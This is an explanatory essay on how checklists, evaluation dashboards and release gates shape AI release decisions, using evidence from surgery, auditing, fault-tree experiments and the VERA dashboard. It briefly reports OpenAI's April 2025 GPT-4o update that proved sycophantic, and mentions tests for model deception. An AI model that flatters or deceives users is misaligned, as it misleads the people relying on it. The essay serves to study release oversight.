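# How staff use safety checklists, evaluation dashboards and release gates in AI deployment decisions

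## How a release decision is made, and when an aid checks judgement

A release decision is the choice of whether to make an AI system, or a new version of one, available to the public, a company's customers or its own employees. First, staff test the system, record what they found and bring the results to someone with the authority to approve, delay or refuse the release. Staff do much of this work with decision aids, tools that structure, summarise or score the evidence. A checklist is a fixed list of items that staff must do or confirm before a system may proceed. An evaluation dashboard is a screen that condenses test results into scores, colours or rankings for reviewers. A release gate is a point a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions or a named person approves it.

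Ordinary software goes through release gates too, but summarising the evidence is harder to avoid with language models. A conventional program should return the same output for the same input, so engineers can compare each output with the expected one. A language model can word its answer differently each time, and many questions have no single right answer. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), an account of a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas, gives this as the reason practitioners evaluate such models statistically, over large sets of test questions. A full run can produce thousands of lines of results, more than any manager will read, so someone has to summarise them.

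### One update, from training to release

Suppose an insurer runs a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about claims, and its engineers have just trained a new version of the model. The insurer is invented, but the steps it follows resemble those that real organisations have described.

The engineers first try the new model themselves, asking it about burst pipes and stolen bicycles to see whether anything seems off. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 12 described starting this way, with what they call "vibe checks". The engineers then run automated tests, which in the insurer's case consist of 4,000 stored questions. Some of these questions have the right answer on file. For the rest, a second AI model, called a model grader, marks the answers against a written rubric.

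All this produces a folder of log files that the head of claims, who has to approve the release, will never open. BNP Paribas divides the work similarly. Engineers run the tests, the model owner and business managers approve, and compliance or risk staff supervise. Quériaux and colleagues saw engineers bring a summary slide to the review meeting, where the reviewers had no way to question its numbers.

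The insurer's dashboard has eleven rows, one for each quality the company cares about, rated green, amber or red, with an overall score at the top. Someone chose those rows and the formula for the overall score long before the meeting. One data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that her team had picked the F1 score, which combines two measures of error, because it was the easiest way to have one number. The team wanted people to be able to use it even if they didn't know what an F1 score was.

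Meanwhile, the release manager works through the checklist, checking whether the privacy team has approved the training data, whether the engineers can switch back to the old model within an hour, and whether a native speaker has tried the assistant in French. No native speaker has, so the head of claims signs a waiver, a recorded permission to proceed despite an unmet condition.

At the gate, software compares the test results with thresholds, the values that trigger action. The insurer has a hard gate for its safety tests, so a failure there blocks the release. For everything else it has an advisory gate, which produces a recommendation that the head of claims may reject. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture in the company's reviews of updates to ChatGPT's models. Safety evaluations, mostly about direct harm by malicious users, could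 block a launch, while OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. In the same document, it committed to treating hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch. At the insurer, the head of claims approves the release, and two per cent of customers get the new version for a week. If their feedback looks normal, everyone gets it.

Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models add a layer of review for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and more senior people make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests feed a Capabilities Report, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads it and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft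 a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board. Anthropic writes these reports every three to six months rather than for each release, but adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, under which senior leaders review test results as part of a "go/no-go decision". It reports no clear mention in the framework of anyone whose job is to advise and challenge those leaders. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

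### False releases and false holds

A false release lets out a system that someone should have stopped, while a false hold stops one that was fit to release. If the insurer releases a new model that invents policy terms, customer complaints will probably reveal the mistake within weeks. If the new model is better than the old one but the head of claims sends it back because of a badly written test question, nobody may ever discover the mistake, because customers never use the held version.

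Setting a threshold means trading the risk of blocking a good release against the risk of passing a bad one. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a company's in-house marketing assistant. The gate requires a task success rate of 80%, although versions before the study usually scored between 92% and 95%. The gap is deliberate, so that developers can keep adding features without failing the gate. However, a version whose success rate has dropped ten points can still pass on that measure.

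### Checking judgement and replacing it

How much an aid reduces either error depends on how people use it. An aid checks judgement when people form a view of the system without it and investigate when its output differs from their view. It replaces judgement when people form their view from the aid or let its output settle the matter.

The same dashboard can check a person's judgement or replace it. The head of claims might spend an hour with the new model and note that it seems fine except for shaky answers on flood damage. If she then opens the dashboard, sees flood claims marked green, and asks an engineer to pull up the underlying answers, she is using it to check her judgement, even if the answers show she was wrong. If she instead opens the dashboard first, sees a column of green, tries four or five questions with that in mind, and signs off on the release, she has still used the model,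 but her view came from the dashboard.

Doctors face the same choice of order. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), a study of how professionals in several fields take up AI, describes two ways clinicians may work with a model that reads cases. They may start by reviewing the model's reading, or they may make an initial diagnosis before seeing it and then make a final one. The order matters even if the model is the same, because people tend to follow an automated aid instead of looking for information themselves, which psychologists call automation bias.

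Even when testers form their own view first, decision-makers can favour the metrics over it, as happened at OpenAI with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Some gates are designed to make the decision themselves. Maiorano's gate promotes a version that meets all five of its thresholds and immediately rejects one if any measure falls below a critical line, such as 70% of its threshold. Anything in between goes on hold while engineers investigate.

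People therefore judge only the doubtful cases, so they can rescue a good version that narrowly failed but don't recheck a bad one that passed cleanly. Analysts at the company occasionally review flagged answers, but mainly to sort the held versions and add test questions. This is reasonable for an internal marketing tool. If a company used the same design for a riskier product, human review would help keep good versions from being held but do almost nothing to stop bad ones from being released.

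OpenAI's framework leaves more room for judgement. Its test thresholds are only "indicative", the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment", and the advisory group can order a deeper study. The group may also recommend no further action when scores stay below the thresholds. Whether the tests check judgement or replace it depends on how closely the group examines those scores, which outsiders cannot tell from the written policy.

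Explicit assurances that a gate does not replace human judgement are open to the same doubt. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) presents a six-stage release gate for models that help banks detect fraud and money laundering. One stage is a panel of model graders, and the paper includes a statement that the gate does not replace human investigators or final compliance review. Those people still have a say, but a compliance reviewer who starts from the gate's score and finds no reason to doubt it has let the score replace their own judgement.

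Replacing a reviewer's judgement with an aid can be sensible. A team that ships changes every day cannot hold a meeting for each one, and OpenAI cites its faster pace of deployment as a reason to want evaluations that scale. An aid may also be better than the available reviewers. But the aid and the reviewer count as only one safeguard when the reviewer's view comes from the aid.

### What an independent view is worth

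Some arithmetic shows how much that mistake can cost. The figures are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose the aid misses 20% of unsafe systems, the reviewer also misses 20%, and either of them can block a release. An unsafe system then gets out only if both miss it. When their misses are unrelated, that happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases, or 4%. When their misses tend to coincide, one has to add the covariance of the two, which here is r × 0.2 × 0.8, where r is the correlation between the misses. So:

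joint miss rate = 0.04 + 0.16r

At r = 0.5 the rate is 12%. At r = 1 the aid and the reviewer miss exactly the same systems, so the reviewer adds nothing and the rate is 20%.

Independent checks also block more safe systems than positively correlated ones do. If each of the two checks blocks 10% of safe systems, and their false alarms are unrelated, together they block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If their false alarms have correlation r, the figure is 0.19 − 0.09r. The table uses the same r for misses and false alarms, but the two correlations can differ in practice.

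| Correlation r | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many systems are unsafe and how much harm each kind of error does. If 10 of 100 systems are unsafe, a process with independent views makes 0.4 false releases and 17.1 false holds on average, while one whose reviewer copies the aid makes 2 false releases and 9 false holds. Independence thus prevents 1.6 false releases but adds about eight false holds, so it is worthwhile if a false release does more than roughly five times the harm of a false hold. That is clearly true for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but may well not be for a tool that suggests subject lines for emails.

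Investigating disagreements between the reviewer and the aid can reduce false holds. When their assessments are independent, 18 of the 19 percentage points of false holds come from systems that only one of the two blocked, and a closer look could clear many of them. But the investigation can also clear unsafe systems by mistake. For 32% of unsafe systems, exactly one of the two raises the alarm. If the investigation wrongly clears half of those, the share of unsafe systems released rises from 4% to 20%, which is no better than having the reviewer copy the aid.

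Reading the aid first raises r, and so does shared evidence. If no test covers invented policy terms, and the reviewer looks only at what the tests cover, both will miss that fault. Neither van der Maden and colleagues nor Quériaux and colleagues measured anything like r among release staff. Maiorano compared two automated checks, a gate and a model grader, on a sample of 60 cases and found that they agreed barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The gate caught slow responses and misrouted questions, which do not show in the text of an answer, and the grader caught poor content that the gate had let through. This suggests that checks that look at different things can be close to independent. However, agreement between verdicts is different from correlation between misses, and a result from two automated checks may not apply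 to a manager with a launch date to meet.

### How far evidence from other fields carries

Few studies directly examine the people who release AI systems. Van der Maden and colleagues asked how teams evaluate their products, but not how anyone approves them. Quériaux and colleagues timed ten people, nine of them AI researchers, as they looked up facts on a dashboard, with no release at stake. Maiorano reports on one system at one company. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide to do this than about public releases. Much of the evidence on decision aids therefore has to come from experiments on automation and from medicine, auditing, hiring and the courts.

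That evidence applies only partly to release work, because major release decisions are rare. A committee that sees a handful of models a year cannot get a feel for how often an aid errs, unlike someone who judges a hundred cases in an afternoon. Small updates are more frequent. Maiorano's gate ran 38 times in four weeks, so the engineers who worked with it are closer to the people in a laboratory study.

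Groups also make release decisions, but many experiments test one person at a screen. A committee can pool several independent views or adopt the view of whoever speaks first, and we cannot predict which will happen from findings about individuals.

Release committees also get slow feedback. An experimenter knows the right answer to every case and can reveal it immediately, but a committee may wait months to learn that a system it released was unsafe, and it almost never learns that a system it held back was safe. Its members therefore have little chance to correct too much or too little trust in their aids. For these reasons, the size of an effect in a hospital or courtroom is a poor guide to its size in a release meeting. The mechanism behind the effect is more likely to apply, especially if studies in several fields have found the same one.

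## Checklists: how they work and what they leave out

The simplest use of a checklist is to remind people what to do. The insurer's engineers know that they should be able to switch back to the old model within an hour, but in a busy week they may forget to test this, and a line on a list makes that less likely. A checklist can also force a pause, because someone has to stop working to go through it. If people have to answer aloud, it gets them to speak to each other. It can also give junior staff permission to stop a launch, because it is easier to tell a senior manager that item six is still open than to tell her that she is about to make a mistake.

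The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist combines all these uses in 19 items, which surgical teams go through aloud at three points in an operation. Before the anaesthetic, the nurse and the anaesthetist confirm who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut and whether the patient has a known allergy. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each raise their concerns about the case. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the team has counted its needles, sponges and instruments.

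Many supporters of the surgical safety checklist care more about the conversation it prompts than about its items. Pugel, Simianu and colleagues, in *Use of the Surgical Safety Checklist to Improve Communication and Reduce Complications*, call it a "scaffold" for better attitudes to teamwork and communication. *Checking In On The Checklist*, by the surgical safety charity Lifebox, presents it as a way to empower operating-room staff. These supporters may well be right, but their view is hard to test. The best-known study of the checklist, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), could not measure how often teams held the introductions and briefings.

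### Working from a list and confirming with one

Airline pilots used checklists long before surgeons did. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a report for NASA, distinguished two ways of using them. With a do-list, a pilot reads out the steps one at a time, and the crew performs each before moving to the next. With the challenge-and-response method, the crew sets up the aircraft from memory, then uses the list to verify the setup.

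When someone skips a line on a do-list, the crew usually skips the step too, because nothing else prompts them to take it. With challenge and response, the crew works from memory and then checks the list, so a step stays undone only if they forget it and also miss it on the list. A reviewer who forms a view before opening the dashboard has the same advantage of two separate checks.

However, the two checks are separate only if the crew keeps them separate. A pilot who believes he set the flaps can answer "set" without looking at the lever. Degani and Wiener warned that even pilots who look may see an item in the correct position when it isn't, because they expect it to be there. The two misses in the earlier arithmetic are then correlated, and the second check adds little.

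Release checklists mostly confirm work that other people have already done. The insurer's release manager asks whether the privacy team has reviewed the training data rather than reviewing it herself. But if the engineers receive the checklist six weeks before the launch, they will probably plan their work around it and so turn it into a do-list. This can help, since somebody may then find a French speaker in time. However, nobody has asked what this particular model needs, and because the list is now both the plan and the check on it, the check won't catch anything the plan leaves out.

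### The surgical trials

Haynes and colleagues tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from a teaching hospital in Seattle to a district hospital in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 after. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by over a third in less than a year.

Hospitals around the world adopted the list quickly, and Ontario's health ministry required hospitals there to report publicly how often they used it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures from the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist, and found almost no change.

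Both studies compared outcomes before and after, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, reduced this problem with a stepped-wedge trial. Groups began using the checklist at different times, in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison for those that had started. The last row of the table shows the trial's main results, as reported in a newsletter article, Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015).

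| Study | Setting | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 Ontario hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 Norwegian hospitals, random order of starting | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

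The levels can't be compared across rows, partly because the studies covered different patients and recorded complications differently. The changes need explaining, especially the gap between those in the first two rows.

Urbach and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in deaths even among Ontario's higher-risk patients. The death rate went from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients and from 1.71% to 1.58% among inpatients, both far short of a halving. These groups matter because the overall death rate may have had little room to fall. About 61% of the procedures were day cases, and a fifth were eye operations, which are rarely fatal.

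The checklist may still have had a modest effect in Ontario. The estimated odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which rules out an effect as large as that of 2009. If the measured difference in the death rate was real and due to the checklist, the checklist prevented roughly 64 deaths across the province in three months. Most hospital managers would be glad of that, even though it is far less than the earlier study led people to expect.

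Another possibility is that the improvements reported in the 2009 study had causes other than the list. Besides the list, each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, an administration that had agreed to support the work, a visit from the main investigators, and feedback on what its staff had been doing badly. The teams may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that their results held whether or not a member of the study staff was in the room. That is somewhat reassuring, but the teams could have known they were in a study even when no observer was present.

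The figures for individual hospitals are also puzzling. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics within an hour before the first cut. At one hospital, teams completed all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient received all six in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The likely explanation for the second case is that the share of patients who got their antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections dropped sharply. In the first case, the improvement could have come from the talking, the other items on the list, or something outside the list, and the data don't show which.

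The Norwegian trial makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to chance or to general improvement over time. But it took place in only two hospitals, and the staff knew whether they were using a checklist, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the attention that a trial brings.

### Ticking without doing

Checklist supporters tend to prefer the explanation that Ontario's hospitals filled in the checklist without carrying out the checks. Hospitals across the province reported using it in at least 98% of operations from the middle of 2010 on. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted such figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014).

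Studies that sent observers into operating rooms give good reason to doubt that teams use checklists as intended. Singer, Molina and Li (2016) had trained observers rate how completely surgical teams went through the checklist, and teams carried it out as intended in only 3% of cases. Teams completed more of it when the surgeon believed in it and the members worked well together. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list. Even in the eight well-supported hospitals of the 2009 study, only 56.7% of patients received all six measures once the checklist was in place.

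Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, showed how a hospital can report high completion while its teams leave out part of the list. The researchers watched 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Canada and talked to the nurses who kept the records. In one operation, the nurse had already ticked every box while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. Teams rarely held the debriefing at the end, and the nurses agreed that they never did it, but the screens they showed the researchers always had the debriefing boxes ticked.

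The software was partly the cause. The hospital based its reports on an electronic form, separate from the checklist that the surgical team was supposed to go through aloud. If a nurse left a box empty, the form could be returned to her as an error weeks later, when she no longer remembered the operation. She could in principle tick "no", but most nurses did not see that as a real option. At the time, the hospital only had to report the percentage of operations in which the team had performed the checklist, and nobody audited the figures.

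The permission to stop had not worked as intended either. Nurses were reluctant to question surgeons, some of whom could be rude, and the researchers saw no surgeon pause to check that the nurse could keep track of the checklist. Even when a checklist permits junior staff to speak up, they will learn not to if the hospital never backs them.

These observations date from 2017 to 2019 and come from one hospital, so they don't show what happened across Ontario in 2010. The ticking explanation can also be used to excuse any disappointing result, because if complications don't fall, one can always say that staff didn't use the checklist properly. To test the explanation, one would have to show that patients do better when teams really complete the list, and this is hard. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams had fully completed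 the checklist, but did not fall among those with partly completed or uncompleted lists. An effect of that size is hard to believe. Teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding and they have to hurry, and those patients are also more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think that such selection explains much of the difference.

Which explanation is right may not matter much to a company deciding whether to require a release checklist. The Ontario result came after an authority told organisations to use a checklist and then counted how often they reported using it. If the effect was small because staff ticked boxes without doing the checks, a company that introduces its checklist in the same way should expect a small effect too.

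Staff can sincerely approve of a checklist and still skip part of it, such as the debriefing when the next patient is waiting, so their approval is not reliable evidence that they use it fully. For *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) spent 112 hours observing operating theatres in two British hospitals and one African one, and interviewed 39 people. Many of the interviewees saw value in the checklist, although the researchers met some resentment in all three hospitals.

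The insurer could make empty ticks less likely by replacing yes/no items with questions that require details. An engineer can fill in "Rollback tested: yes/no" in a second, whether or not anyone ran the test. If nobody ran it, the engineer would have to invent details to answer "How many minutes did the rollback take, and who ran it?" The release manager can also check the answer against the logs. More detailed questions still don't help staff find faults that the checklist doesn't cover.

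### Items that are not on the list

Every checklist leaves things out, and people are bad at noticing what is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) is the classic demonstration. The researchers gave participants a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and asked them to estimate how often each cause was to blame when a car failed to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants received a shorter tree, with three of the named branches removed.

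People with the full tree attributed a combined 47% of failures to "all other problems" and the three branches that were missing from the shortened trees. If people with a shortened tree had kept the missing causes in mind, they should have attributed the same share to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. They moved most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics did better but still attributed only about 22% to "all other problems", compared with the 44% implied by the full tree.

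*An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) found similar neglect among hospitality managers, so the effect extends beyond cars. Its cause is in some dispute. *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (Hirt and Castellan, 1988) raised the possibility that people file a missing cause under one of the remaining branches rather than forget it, for example by treating a faulty ignition as a battery problem. If so, the original experiment exaggerates how much people overlook.

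I doubt that the dispute matters much for a release decision, because a reviewer can go wrong in either way. Suppose the insurer's checklist has no item for invented policy terms. One reviewer never thinks of them, while another assumes that "accuracy tests passed" covers them. If no accuracy test checks for them, both reviewers release the assistant with the same fault.

The experiment also suggests that the usual remedy, adding an "any other concerns?" line at the bottom of the list, may not work well. The fault tree had such a line, and people underused it. Reviewers would probably do better to write down their own worries about the system before they see the official list, and then compare the two. This adapts the challenge-and-response method, with reviewers relying on their own thinking where pilots rely on memory.

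Deciding whether to approve something is more like auditing than like estimating why cars break down. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, Pincus (1989) asked auditors to judge how likely it was that a company's managers had committed fraud. Each auditor read about either a company where there had been fraud or one where there had not, and only some used a questionnaire that listed known warning signs.

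Auditors who used the questionnaire considered more warning signs and agreed more on which ones to consider. But when there was fraud, they were worse at recognising the risk than auditors without the questionnaire. When there was no fraud, the two groups did about equally well. In the terms used for AI releases, the questionnaire increased the risk of a false release without reducing false holds.

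Asare and Wright (2004) found much the same in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*. The auditors in their study also assessed a case of fraud, and those with a standard checklist rated the risk lower than those without one.

The longer list of warning signs could have made auditors less suspicious in at least three ways. One is dilution. If an auditor answers "no" to forty questions and "yes" to three, the three may look unimportant, even if they are the ones that matter. Auditors may also stop looking at the end of the list because completing it makes the search feel complete. Finally, the questionnaire split the evidence into separate items, which may have made auditors less inclined to combine it into a story. The results fit any of these explanations, but they would suggest different changes to a release checklist. Dilution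 would suggest a shorter list, while stopping too early would suggest adding an open-ended search after the last item.

The auditors had to make a judgement from mixed evidence, whereas much of the WHO checklist consists of steps that a team has either taken or not. A list seems better suited to the second kind of task, so the auditors' results don't show that lists always make people worse at finding problems. "Can we switch back within an hour?" belongs on a checklist, but "is this model safe for people in distress?" probably needs someone to investigate, whether or not they then tick a box.

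### Checklists for AI systems

Most research on AI checklists has asked practitioners what they think of them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for finding and reducing unfairness in AI systems. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn ad hoc efforts into a regular process. They also thought it could strengthen the position of employees who raise fairness problems on their own initiative, often without much support, much as a surgical checklist gives staff permission to stop. Madaio and colleagues stressed that these benefits depend on the company's culture. The study is good evidence of what practitioners want from a checklist, but it did not measure whether teams with one released fairer systems or held back any they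 would otherwise have released.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) came closer to examining what practitioners actually do in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*. Fairness toolkits are software packages that measure unfairness, such as whether a model rejects one group of applicants more often than another, and offer ways to reduce it. The researchers asked 30 practitioners to develop a model, with and without toolkits, and analysed what they reported doing.

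The researchers concluded that the toolkits could improve people's practice or make it worse, as one would expect from the fault-tree experiment. A toolkit can make a developer check for a difference between groups she would never have looked for. It can also lead her to assume that the differences it calculates are the only harms to consider, although some harms, such as those to the people whose data went into the model, don't show up in its outputs. The "checkbox culture" in the paper's title is therefore a risk of using a toolkit but not an inevitable result, and the effect depended heavily on the practitioners and the organisations they worked in. Because the task was an exercise, the study cannot show what the same people would have done with a launch date approaching.

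Some checklists turn the answers into a score. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, 2017) proposes a checklist of 28 tests, seven each for a system's data, model, infrastructure and monitoring after release. A team gets half a point for a test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals.

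Because the ML Test Score is the lowest of the four group totals, a team can't make up for a neglected area with good work elsewhere. A team that scores 6 for data, 5.5 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring would average 4.6, but its ML Test Score is 1. Within each group, however, the points are added together, so a team can score 6 out of 7 for its model while skipping the test that matters most for its product. Teams also earn points for running tests, so the score reflects how well a team tests its system much more than how well the system did.

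Breck and colleagues based the rubric on experience with teams at Google and found that even expert teams benefited from going through it. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that produced its model's inputs had no tests. Examples like this show that a checklist can help people find gaps, but not that teams with high scores have fewer failures after release. The rubric also leaves out many of the ways a chat assistant can fail, because it dates from 2017, before companies were building products on large language models.

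More recent research looks at checklists for complying with the law. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into levels of risk and attaches duties to each, so a company has to work out its system's level. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire to help with this and tried it with 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff. The first 11 used it while the researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone while the software recorded their clicks.

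The observed sessions showed that people can complete every item and still misclassify their system. The Act bans certain uses of AI, and the questionnaire asked whether the system was intended for any of them. Several participants answered with possible misuses in mind, and often misclassified their system as a result. Others had trouble with the term "safety component", which the Act defines differently from the EU's rules on machinery. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that someone who knows the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing. Such a mistake can remove a legal duty, so it could also remove items from every later checklist the company uses.

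Only half of the observed participants who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help. Among the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. They rated the availability of an expert contact very highly, but only about 9% clicked to see who the contact was. Some may not have needed one, but this gap is a reason to be cautious about studies that collect only ratings. Schnitzer and colleagues recorded real behaviour on real systems, which is more than most studies of AI checklists do. However, they deliberately shifted their focus from accuracy, which an earlier study had measured, to how people used the tool and what support they wanted.

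A language model can do part of the checking. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) notes that several commercial products give staff a separate questionnaire for each law. With the paper's own tool, staff write one structured description of their system, and a language model compares it with five laws and policies in under two minutes, for about three dollars. The tool's ratings of violations correlated with human experts' ratings at 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. The twelve practitioners who tried it took 28 minutes on average to describe their systems, and were very confident that they could identify the risks in the resulting report.

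Yang and colleagues measured the tool's accuracy and its users' confidence, but not whether those users then made better decisions. The tool also relies on a description that staff write. If they leave out that the system keeps recordings of customers' calls, the model cannot find a problem with the recordings. A reviewer is even less likely to notice an omission from the description form than one from the checklist itself.

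Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, say that most existing approaches to evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable or effective. They propose that outside experts interview everyone involved with a system and rate it against a table of good practices. The researchers tried this on two real systems, one that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing support, and found specific problems in both. They also consulted six experts, whose views were mostly favourable. The researchers call this early evidence and say the framework needs larger and longer studies.

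Even a small study could go further by borrowing the design Pincus used with auditors in 1989. Researchers could take an AI system with a known fault and a similar one without it, give some reviewers a checklist and others none, and count how many in each group would release each system. They could then repeat the study with a checklist that doesn't mention the fault.

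## Evaluation dashboards: what readers learn and what they miss

A dashboard summarises thousands of lines of test results so that reviewers don't have to read them all. Its designers decide which results to combine, how much weight to give each one and which scores appear green, but a reviewer who looks only at the colour sees none of those decisions. VERA, the dashboard at BNP Paribas, is a good example to examine because Quériaux and colleagues published its weights and scores and tested how well people could read it.

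VERA's developers built it after a year of preparing release decisions at a bank, where they kept running into three problems. Reviewers could not use the test software, which ran from a command line, so they depended on engineers and their summary slides. Scores arrived in a table with no link to the tests behind them. When someone in one review asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, staff had to search a 209-line log for ten of the model's responses. Staff also wrote the release documents after the tests, so if an engineer repeated or updated a run, nobody could be sure which run the filed numbers came from.

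With VERA, reviewers can start a test run from a browser, click on a score to see the tests behind it and one of the model's answers, and export documents that identify the run they describe. Only five of the nine people who tried to start a run without help succeeded at the first attempt, although participants rated the ease of doing so at 4.11 out of 5 on average. Quériaux and colleagues did not test whether the exported documents prevent mix-ups.

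### From test questions to a coloured band

VERA takes its structure from COMPL-AI, a research project that translated the EU's AI Act into 18 technical requirements. Existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can measure 12 of them. Quériaux and colleagues chose five of these for four trial runs because they lacked the computing power for all 12.

VERA's capability score is the easiest of its scores to trace from a model's answers. VERA samples questions from five benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and compares the model's result on each benchmark with an internal pass mark. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, passed four of the five, so its capability score is 0.800. Two of the other three models in the trial also scored 0.800. A reader cannot tell from the score whether those two models passed narrowly or easily, or whether they failed the same benchmark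 as Llama.

Capability does not count towards VERA's headline number, the "Trust Factor", because a more capable model is not necessarily a safer one. The Trust Factor is a weighted average of four other requirements, multiplied by 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calculation is:

0.35 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.750 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000 = 0.664

| Requirement | Weight | Score | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
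| Cyber resilience | 0.35 | 0.375 | 13.1 |
| Toxicity | 0.25 | 0.750 | 18.8 |
| Privacy | 0.20 | 0.728 | 14.6 |
| Robustness | 0.20 | 1.000 | 20.0 |
| Trust Factor | 1.00 | | 66.4 |

The green band starts at 70, so Llama's gauge is orange at 66.4. If each of the four requirements had a weight of 0.25, the same answers would total 71.3 and the gauge would be green. Equal weights would also put Llama ahead of Mistral 7B, which would score 70.6. With VERA's weights, Mistral 7B is ahead at 67.0.

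Equal and unequal weights are both choices, and neither set is the correct one. A bank has good reasons to care more about cyber resilience than about rude language. But a manager who would approve a green model and send back an orange one should know that, in this case, the colour depends on how much weight the bank gives to cyber resilience.

Quériaux and colleagues call the Trust Factor a "navigational summary rather than a verdict" and describe the limits of the colour bands as policy choices. In VERA's first version, staff who disagreed about a weight had to change the code and release new software. They can now change a settings file, and VERA records the weights with each run so that an auditor can later see which ones applied. But the gauge still shows only one number. A simple improvement would be to show the totals under several reasonable sets of weights, so that a manager would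 see "66 to 71, depending on the weights" and ask why. Quériaux and colleagues did not try this, and they leave to future work how far VERA's verdicts depend on such choices.

Two of the four scores could not differ between models. VERA's usual robustness test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and the bank's setup did not provide them. VERA therefore used a simpler fallback test, on which all four models scored a perfect 1.000. The privacy score comes from a scan of 230 invented banking documents and doesn't involve the model, so it was 0.728 for all four. Together, these two scores gave every model 34.6 points, more than half of Llama's total.

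VERA marks fallback results because someone in an earlier review mistook an unmarked one for a normal measurement. It also lists them above the healthy results, where reviewers are more likely to see them. However, the mark does not appear on the gauge. If VERA left out the fallback result and rescaled the other weights, as it does when a run doesn't cover a requirement, Llama's total would drop to 58.0. Quériaux and colleagues did not ask their study participants about fallback results, so it is unclear whether readers notice the mark or know how to interpret it.

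### What readers found and what they lost track of

In the reading study, ten people answered six factual questions about a completed evaluation from its raw files, then six similar questions using VERA. They got 27 of 60 answers right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard.

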